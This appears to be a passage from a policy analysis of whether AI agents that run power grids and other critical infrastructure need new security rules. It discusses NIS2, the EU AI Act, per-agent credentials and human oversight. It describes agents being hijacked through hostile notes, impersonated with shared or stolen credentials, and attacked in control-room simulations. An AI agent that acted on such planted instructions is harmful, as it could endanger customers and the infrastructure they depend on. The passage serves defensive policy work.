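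These standards allow shared accounts if the operator knows which people may use them. They have also long defined interactive remote access as access by a person, and excluded communication between systems from that definition. An AI agent that logs in and issues commands is software acting as a human user would, so an operator and an auditor could disagree about which requirements apply.

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers sectors including energy, transport, health and water, and member states put it into effect through national law. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including access control, supply-chain security and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures.

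The directive doesn't mention separate identities for agents. An implementing regulation for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses comes closer, because it requires unique identities for network and information systems and their users. A regulator could treat each agent as a system, or the whole swarm as a single system. Either way, that regulation doesn't apply to electricity distributors.

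The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, provide automatic logging, make human oversight possible and protect the systems against manipulation. Operators must assign competent people to oversee them. The EU has deferred these duties to 2 December 2027.

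A safety component is roughly something that protects people, property or the infrastructure itself, such as a system that monitors water pressure. An agent that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably qualify, while one that only schedules maintenance probably would not. Eastmere's planner falls between the two. The Act requires logs that make a high-risk system's operation traceable, but even for these systems it does not specify that every agent must have its own credential.

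Voluntary guidance may still matter legally. The December principles state that they impose no requirements. But after an incident, an operator under NIS2 might struggle to argue that its measures were appropriate if its agents all shared a key and six agencies from five countries had advised against sharing keys.

### Whether operators need new rules

ASD's ACSC and its partners lean towards the view that existing security rules are enough if operators apply them. They advise managing agents within established security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Biometric Update reports that more respondents to NIST favoured "evolutionary" agent standards than "revolutionary" ones. The impersonation incidents also support relying on existing rules, because they involved default passwords, stolen tokens and accounts without a second login check, which were well-known problems before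 AI agents existed.

The argument is weaker for hijacking, because an operator could follow every rule on passwords and accounts and still let a genuine agent act on a hostile note. The agencies concede that governance designed for people doesn't always transfer to agents.

Others want a mandate or a firmer standard. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that security practices published by NIST and its partners in October leave out identity, and wants a separate identity for every agent. He has a commercial interest as co-founder of a security company, but the surveys suggest that voluntary advice leaves many agents with shared or borrowed logins. There is also an economic argument for rules, because if a hijacked agent blacks out a district, most of the losses fall on customers who had no say in Eastmere's security budget. Judie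 Rinearson, a payments lawyer, told the conference covered by Biometric Update that agents will need regulation in the long term if people are to trust them, though she was discussing online purchases.

The main objection to a detailed mandate is that it would be premature. NIST doesn't think current technology meets all its principles, so a law that prescribed today's formats could lock in their gaps. Operators might also meet the requirements without making their systems secure. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, each participant had its own signing key, but a shared secret still let one of them raise a payment limit. A short rule that every agent must have its own revocable credential would be easier to defend now, because the technology exists and an inspector can check compliance by revoking one agent's credential and seeing whether the others keep working.

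The most cautious position is to keep agents out of physical control for now. The low-risk rule in the May guidance suggests this, and the December principles do so for safety decisions. The evidence best supports this position for language models that switch power or run a plant, since the attacks on control-room agents often succeeded in simulation and none of those tests used real equipment. It would also change little for most electricity companies, because few appear to have given agents such control.

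A general ban would do more harm where agents already do useful work on live equipment. In its announcements, Deutsche Telekom does not mention any harm from its swarm's automatic changes, although this is the company's own account and there has been no known attack on the swarm. A rule based on consequences could allow small, reversible changes to a mobile network while still forbidding an agent to switch power to a hospital.

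Agents that have no access to the controls can still influence the people who do. California's outage agents only write reports and raise alerts, but staff use these to make decisions. If someone falsified the data behind a report, an operator could give the wrong order.
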